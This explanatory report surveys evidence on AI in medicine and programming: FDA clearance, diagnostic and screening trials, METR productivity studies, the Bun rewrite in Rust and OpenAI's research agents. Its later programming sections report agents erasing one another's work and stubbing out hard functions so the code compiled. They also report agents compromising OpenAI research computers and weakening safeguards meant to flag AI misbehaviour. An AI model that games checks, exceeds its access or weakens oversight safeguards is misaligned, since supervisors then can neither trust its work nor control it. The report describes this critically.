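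A medical device can contain a model with broader abilities than the device's approved use. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product that runs on a foundation model, but the FDA has cleared it only to detect and locate suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The FDA's list is therefore a count of specialised products and poor evidence of what kind of model they contain. The FDA has said it will look for ways to tag devices that use foundation models, including language models.

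The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices that generate text. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Guidance on AI is among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, has received a "breakthrough" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This gives a company closer contact with the FDA during review, but not permission to sell.

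General models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini mostly reach doctors and patients without going through this process. A chatbot offered for general use is not normally a medical device. US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided it doesn't analyse images and clinicians can check the basis for its advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Specialised products may therefore dominate approvals while general models answer far more medical questions.

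Clearance is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### Doctors with a chatbot

A randomised trial published by Goh and colleagues in 2024 tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors with diagnosis. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and suggested next steps. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in.

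The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. With so few cases, its true advantage over doctors without AI could have been from 2 to 30 percentage points. The researchers also carefully wrote the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors received no training in using GPT-4.

Later experiments had better results. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025), 20 clinicians worked through 302 difficult published cases, two to a case. One could use a search engine and standard references, and the other also had AMIE, a language model that Google had optimised for diagnosis. A clinician succeeded if the right diagnosis was among their first ten suggestions. Also in 2025, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of ChatGPT that followed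 a set procedure. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences.

| Experiment | Clinicians without the AI | Clinicians with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Google, AMIE | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted ChatGPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The measures differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last two experiments found augmentation, but none found synergy, the same pattern as in the 106 experiments on people working with AI. Everett and colleagues may have found a larger gain than Goh's trial partly because their procedure prevented doctors from overlooking a disagreement with the AI. The difference between Everett and colleagues' clinicians and the AI alone could be due to chance.

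Goh's team also tested GPT-4 on decisions about treatment and further care, which often have no single right answer. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, though they took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

A written case is also easier for an AI because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Rao and colleagues, which found that models were very accurate at final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider. Doctors need that list most at the start, before the tests that would settle the diagnosis.

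### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for a system called MAI-DxO on a test in which the AI has to collect the facts itself. The system starts with a short description of a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests at an estimated price, and revise its diagnosis as answers arrive. Several agents propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another's conclusions before the system gives its final answer.

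MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The study compared the AI only with individual generalists, but the complex cases would normally go to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would be better off.

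Microsoft reported no results for doctors using MAI-DxO, so the study measured neither augmentation nor synergy. A planned study at a Boston hospital may not measure them either, because patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors reach independently.

Microsoft's diagnostic system is a specialised product that can run on general models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek. Most of the improvement came from better underlying models, and it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier version scored 80% with OpenAI's o3. Without Microsoft's software, o3 scored 78.6%, but its tests cost over three times as much, so the software's main contribution was cheaper testing.

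Microsoft is still pursuing specialised models. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes plans to build a frontier model for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The clinic's patient records could give the model the private data that most medical models have lacked.

### Patients with a chatbot

People with no medical training benefited even less from a chatbot than Goh's doctors did. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of a patient's situation, then had to name a condition that might explain it and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different general model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

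When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot did better at naming a condition, at about 47%, and no worse at choosing what to do.

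In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 70% of the time. In about half of those conversations, the person's final answer did not include a relevant condition. Models usually suggested more than one condition, and people were not good at picking the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

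Conversation helped people in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, but the question was already written out in full. A patient has to decide which facts matter, and doctors are trained to do that. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second could persist even with a perfect model if people still didn't recognise its best answer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

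The MASAI trial in Sweden had a very different result. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a purpose-built system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

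| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
| Share of women called back who had no cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 93 | 82 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings. Most of the reduction follows from the design, which gives two readings to mammograms that the AI scores 10 and one to the rest. Without AI, every mammogram gets two readings, so 1,000 mammograms need 2,000. If about a tenth score 10, the AI group needs about 1,100, which is 45% fewer.

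The last row matters most to patients, because cancers that appear between screenings are often aggressive. The AI group had fewer of them, but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial showed only that AI was no worse. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. This suggests that many of the extra cancers might safely have been found at the next screening instead, and some may never have caused harm.

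MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show synergy. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing for synergy. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and if any of them flagged an image, radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

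| Readers before the discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist using AI found more cancers than two radiologists or the AI alone. The margins are small, but they suggest that a radiologist and AI can do better together than either does alone. The AI was a purpose-built system rather than a general model.

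### Why screening gained more than diagnosis

In both Swedish studies, the organisers decided in advance what the AI would do. MASAI's radiologists didn't have to decide whether to consult the system or what to ask it, because Transpara read every image and flagged the riskiest ones for extra attention. In Goh's trial, the doctor and GPT-4 both attempted the whole task, and the doctor then had to decide which answer was better. Under the override formula, this arrangement gets riskier as the AI's advantage over the doctor grows.

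The AI in screening also received the same image as the radiologist, so no information was lost in a conversation. Another reason screening suits a division of labour is that only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer that standard screening finds, and a second radiologist rarely adds anything on a clearly normal image. Doctors diagnosing sick patients have no such large group of easy cases to set aside.

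A general model can also be built into clinicians' routine work. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI tested a system based on GPT-4o in 39,849 patient visits in 2025. It ran in the background while clinicians filled in records and interrupted them only if it found a possible serious mistake. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study did not establish that patients recovered better. Still, it suggests that how clinicians use an AI can matter more than whether the model is general or purpose-built.

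German screening centres used a similar check. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but software from the company Vara classified it as highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. In a study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they did not. Radiologists chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

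In September 2026, Vara received European certification, covering 32 countries, to report normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, Blake reports. If screening programmes adopt this, a purpose-built system will handle the easy majority of cases on its own and people will read only the rest, whereas general models in medicine still mostly give advice.

Radiologists would also get less practice on normal images, and doctors' skills may decline when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

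## Programming: from suggestions to agents

Programmers have gone further than doctors in letting AI do the work itself. By February 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to METR (2026).

### What the programmer does at each stage

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a typical small job, which was to fix a program for dividing text into sentences. The program had split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three, one for each exclamation mark. The table shows how a programmer might fix the bug with each generation of tools.

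| Stage | What the AI does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion, from 2021 | Suggests the next few lines | Finds the faulty code, starts typing, and accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| Chat, from 2022 | Explains the fault and writes a corrected version | Pastes code in and out, runs it, and reports any errors |
| Agent, from about 2024 | Finds the file, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail | Describes the bug and reviews the finished change |
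| Many agents, 2026 | Write, review and test code in parallel, sometimes for days | Writes the instructions, watches for repeated mistakes and decides what to release |

Line completion is strictly a tool, because nothing enters the program until the programmer accepts it. The main change came when agents could run code. Programmers no longer had to copy error messages back to the model, and they stopped seeing each failed attempt.

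### Coding models and general models

OpenAI's first coding model, Codex, was a specialised version of GPT-3, trained further on public code in 2021. It solved 28.8% of the short problems in the HumanEval test, while GPT-3 solved none. GitHub's completion product, Copilot, ran on a descendant of Codex. But in March 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex and pointed customers to its general models. GPT-4, released that month, scored 67% on HumanEval. OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its programming agent.

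Companies that sell programming products have since returned to separate coding models. Cursor, a code editor now called Grok Build, had a commercial reason to do so. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026).

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but left this out of its announcement and acknowledged it only after users noticed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor first did more pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* adds that the reinforcement learning took place in a close imitation of the software in which customers would use the model. About a quarter of the total computing went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own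 training, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Its successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May with the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. *Model Drop* compares it with the leading general models of the time.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's own test | 63.2% | 61.6–64.8% | 59.2% |
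| SWE-bench Multilingual, repairs in several programming languages | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, work with typed commands | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Composer 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 on all three tests, but GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher on the third, the test furthest from Cursor's ordinary product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

Composer's price advantage depends on whether the standard or fast version is used. The standard version costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. The fast version, the default when a programmer is waiting, costs six times as much. Without discounts for text it reads repeatedly, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 would cost about $1.13 on the standard version and $6.75 on the fast one.

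| Model | Cost of the job |
|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, standard | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | $5.75 |
| Composer 2.5, fast | $6.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.25 |

A company that runs agents overnight would therefore save a lot, but a programmer who wants quick answers would pay about the same as with a general model. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Cursor quotes an engineer who found Composer 2.5 about eight times cheaper than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, though companies choose favourable customers to quote.

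Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Few product companies could afford that. For the others, the quality of a specialised coding model will still depend on the open-weight general model they start from.

### METR's trial of 2025

Becker and colleagues work at METR, and their randomised trial is the best-known evidence on whether AI makes programmers faster. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their own projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour, and the trial went as follows:

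1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that job.
3. The developer did the job, usually while recording the screen. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to use something else or no AI at all.
4. Another developer usually reviewed the code. The first one then made any corrections and reported the total time.

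The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies the trial's percentages to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
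| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The raw difference was 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Since the developers could ignore the AI, the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when it would help. Some may also have been willing to work more slowly because using the AI took less effort. The recordings show that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use that knowledge.

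Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, programmers using AI finished a simple web server 56% faster. That task was small, self-contained and similar to many examples in a model's training data. Both results can be right, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying theirs to new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial tested for augmentation, measured by time, and found that developers took longer with AI. It could not test for synergy because no agent did the same jobs alone under the same conditions. In separate preliminary work, METR found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of such a job right but left out documentation or tests the project required.

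### What the 2025 result no longer shows

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save time. The original developers took 18% less time with it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

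Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 5% less time and the other two take 90% less, so the true saving is 22%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will measure a saving of only 5%.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found signs of this pattern in the tasks that remained. The average time saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, although the highest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck.

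The 2025 trial is therefore no longer evidence that AI slows experienced programmers down. METR thinks AI was probably speeding them up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The second experiment also began before the November 2025 models were released, which the programmer Willison (2026) considered a turning point for harder coding problems.

Even after doing the work, developers who were 19% slower believed they had been 20% faster. That gap still matters because much of the later evidence comes from programmers' own reports.

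### Measuring output instead

Experiments that have programmers work without AI are getting harder to run, so researchers increasingly measure programmers' output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

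In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. That is a reason for caution about line counts, but padding on that scale would explain only a small part of an eightfold increase.

Epoch AI, a research group, tried to measure the useful work in OpenAI's public Codex repository. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours, though this result depends on the accuracy of the models' estimates.

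Writing code faster can also shift delays to other people, such as reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records from the software company Faros covering 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains.

For AI companies, the broadest evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

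### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring memory-management bugs. Rust prevents many such bugs automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Rewrites like this often overrun because the team keeps adding features to the old version that the new one must then copy (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse*).

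Sumner did not simply ask for a translation. He set up a process:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.
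4. Up to 64 agents worked through about 16,000 errors that Rust's compiler reported.
5. They then fixed failures in Bun's existing tests until every test passed on all six kinds of computer.

Sumner watched the output and intervened when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that set aside or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours.

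Sumner corrected the agents by changing their instructions, so each correction affected everything they did afterwards. In the experiments on AI advice, a person accepts or changes only one answer at a time. This difference is probably why one person could supervise so many agents. Nobody ran the project without him for comparison, but the agents' early mistakes suggest that it would have gone badly with only a single prompt.

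The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version fixed 128 bugs but introduced 19 known ones, all since repaired. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check that always ran in Zig disappeared from the finished Rust program, along with a step inside it. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found traces of it in his own copy.

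Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to Claude Fable 5. The job also suited agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests, with more than a million checks, still worked after the translation because they were written in a third language. The tests checked the code much as Lean checks proofs. Most software projects start with a vaguer goal and far fewer tests.

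### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI research is a harder case, because part of the work is deciding what to try. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well agents did the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and are estimates of how often an agent succeeded without human help.

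| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may not have improved as much as this suggests, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Success varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

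A task that an agent doesn't finish alone can still succeed with help. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but many of the tasks would probably have failed without them. If so, people and agents together completed more tasks than the agents would have alone, and probably worked faster than people would have alone.

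People also still chose the direction, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

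Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, by its estimate. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

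### Is supervising an agent still using a tool?

The programs that translated Bun were agents by the strict definition, since they took thousands of actions without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" more broadly, for any system that people control. Sumner's project is a good test of whether that broader use makes sense when the work lasts for days.

The case for calling it a tool is that Sumner chose the goal and the method, and could stop the agents at any time. They worked on a separate copy of Bun, and none of their code entered the main version until he merged it. Seen this way, eleven days of work produced one very large proposal, which he could accept or reject. Karnofsky's map program also does many calculations that nobody watches before it displays a route.

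The objection is that nobody could really review such a proposal. The final change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. In the busiest hour, the agents saved changes 695 times, about once every five seconds. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the tests and on reviews by other copies of Claude to approve it. If those had missed the same errors as the agents that wrote the code, he might not have noticed.

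Agents can also cause problems before anyone approves their work. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research computers, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In October it said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. A person who inspects only the finished work might not catch either problem.

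The word "tool" therefore describes Sumner's control over the finished code better than it describes how the work was done. He kept control of the release because the agents worked on a copy and he had tests that they had not written. Without those conditions, a supervisor may have the authority to stop an agent but no good way of knowing when to do so. Branwen's argument that competition will push people to drop approvals also applies to independent tests, since a company can save time by having its agents write the tests.
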